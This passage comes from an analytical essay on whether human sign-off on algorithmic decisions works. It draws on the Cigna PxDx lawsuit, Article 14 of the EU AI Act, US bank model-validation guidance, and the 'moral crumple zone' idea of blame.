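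It is harder to show that oversight requirements cause governments to adopt bad systems. Green shows that courts, agencies and vendors cite human oversight when they defend an algorithm. Without that defence, some governments would have dropped the system, but others might have used it with no review, which could be worse. Green's examples can't show which outcome is more common. He has a good answer to this objection in cases like *Loomis*, where the court would not have allowed the system without oversight, because the court's reason for allowing it fails if the oversight doesn't work.

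Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is trustworthy, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement, and that people can oversee it, with evidence from experiments on laypeople and then on the staff who will use it. A city council or the public would then approve or reject the plan, which makes this an approval gate on whether to use the system at all. Green doesn't measure how well councillors would do this, and they may approve a polished report as readily as a valuer does. But they would decide once, with test results to consult, rather than thousands of times in a hurry.

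### Bulk sign-off in health insurance

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the US health insurer Cigna's use of PxDx, a process that flags claims where the treatment doesn't match an approved diagnosis. According to the report, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file, and about 100 hours in total. These figures come from internal records that the journalists obtained, not from a court's findings.

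Patients who sued Cigna in California allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits because they had not alleged enough facts, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. Some plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interest and had competed unfairly. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Drozd decided only that these claims could succeed if the plaintiffs prove those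 facts.

No court has yet decided whether the doctors looked at the files. Both sides were still collecting evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply to represent other patients as a class. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

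The judge let some claims against Cigna proceed because the company itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). A firm that tells clients a valuer checks every report may likewise face a claim if the valuer only clicks a button, even if the law never required a valuer. The firm's software may also have recorded how long the valuer took, which could support the claim.

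### What refusal costs the reviewer

An insurer's doctor who rejects a proposed denial costs her employer money, and a reviewer in any organisation may face personal consequences for withholding approval. Allegheny County requires staff who override an algorithm's recommendation to justify the decision in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The county may have good reasons for this, but staff who accept the recommendation avoid the extra work.

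A reviewer who thinks only of her own time will refuse when

*q* × *B* > *K*,

where *q* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *B* is the trouble she expects if she approves a wrong one, and *K* is the extra work of refusing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a decision is wrong. If it is, there is a one in 20 chance that anyone will find out, and that would cost her 40 hours of meetings and explanations. *B* is then two hours, so approving costs her 12 minutes on average. If refusing takes 20 minutes of paperwork, she approves.

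Most people also care about getting the decision right, so the formula overstates the problem. It still suggests a remedy, which is to make approving and refusing take equal work. If an important decision needs a written reason either way, refusing takes no extra work and she can act on her doubts.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns human oversight into a design requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on public benefits, credit or job applications. Article 14 obliges the company that provides the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Its detailed demands correspond closely to the premises of the argument for a gate:

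| Premise | What Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to do |
|---|---|
| The error is visible and recognisable | Understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions and interpret the output |
| The reviewer looks | Stay aware of automation bias |
| The reviewer is free to refuse | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| Refusal stops the harm | Interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure |

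The second row is the weakest. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. Article 14 also doesn't set a catch rate or specify how companies should measure one. A provider could meet its wording with a good manual and an override button, even if people rarely used the button. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which makes it harder to appoint someone who can't refuse.

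Article 14 adds an approval gate for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and under official guidance on that law, a token human gesture does not count as human involvement.

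### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had to consider whether the people who check a model are free to criticise it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get them fixed. At an approval gate, expertise helps a reviewer recognise an error, while independence and standing make her free to refuse approval.

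Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. It has three parts:

- Validators examine and document the model's design, including its assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data.
- They compare the model's results with what later happened.
- They keep monitoring the model in case its performance declines when markets or customers change.

The first part produces something close to an assumption record. The regulators also advise banks to look for assumptions that several models share, because one false assumption could damage all of them at once. As an exception to the gate, a bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and sets suitable controls, such as restricting its use.

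Banks can compare a model's predictions with what later happens, which gives them feedback that most reviewers never get. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of 1,000 similar loans will default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If the loans are independent, more than 30 would rarely default by chance. So if 35 default, the bank has good evidence that something in the model is wrong, even if every reviewer approved it. A valuation firm could compare its growth forecasts with actual growth in the same way, but it would have to wait years for the results, and with ten valuations a year it would learn slowly.

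The guidance doesn't show that validation reduces losses. The regulators based it on supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and they cite no comparison between banks that validate carefully and banks that don't. Such a comparison would be difficult because the banks with the riskiest models may also validate the most.

The guidance also excludes the AI systems that most need a gate, generative and agentic AI, as too new and fast-changing. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic as well. The valuer's AI-written draft would fall outside it, and her constant-growth calculation might too. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators,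 announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, tells firms in its AI risk guidelines to match their controls to the risk and to how they use AI. Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, describes the guidelines in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. A separate framework from the regulator covers how AI agents are authorised, how firms record the agents' actions, and when a person must review them. Pan argues that a bank should be able to name the risk that each human check controls and show whether the check catches anything. He cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. MongoDB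 sells software to such banks, but the figure helps to explain why managers are tempted to keep requiring a signature while cutting the time spent on checking.

### Who takes the blame

When a check is too weak to work, the person who signed off still gets the blame. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this person's position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote that a person in an automated system may similarly bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

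Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology. The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system that was nearly always wrong.

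The five premises can separate fair blame from a crumple zone. A reviewer who had the evidence, skill, time and authority to stop an error but didn't look deserves blame, as the lawyer who signed in *Mata* clearly does. If the evidence was in a spreadsheet she never received, or she had 1.2 seconds per case, the people who designed the gate deserve more of the blame. Sometimes the person harmed had no part in the check. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered judgment against a client because of his lawyer's fake citations, and on 9 October 2026 it ordered the lawyer to pay about $39,000 in fees and costs.

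The best reply to Elish is that people are more careful when they are named as responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment on accountability supports this, but its participants could see the correct readings and were free to act on them. In the drone experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to the crash, so holding a powerless reviewer responsible may not make that reviewer much more careful.

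The court cases neither confirm nor refute the reply. Reported cases keep rising even though lawyers are personally responsible, but nobody knows how many more there would be if they weren't. The fines alone are probably too small to change much. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and she needs five minutes to check each of 60 citations, the whole check costs $1,500. The median sum in Vaquill's count is $3,000. Even if every unchecked brief contained an invented case, a fine of that size would justify the check only if at least half the lawyers responsible had to pay it. Most reported cases involving lawyers record no payment, so any deterrence must come mostly from fear of suspension, of losing clients and of public embarrassment.

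The people who decide how much time and evidence a reviewer gets also have to bear responsibility. The Illinois court fined the firm five times as much as the partner who used ChatGPT, which gives the firm's managers a reason to fix the review as well as discipline her. A valuation firm could apply the same principle by listing, next to the valuer's signature, the documents she received, the time she had and the manager who set the deadline.
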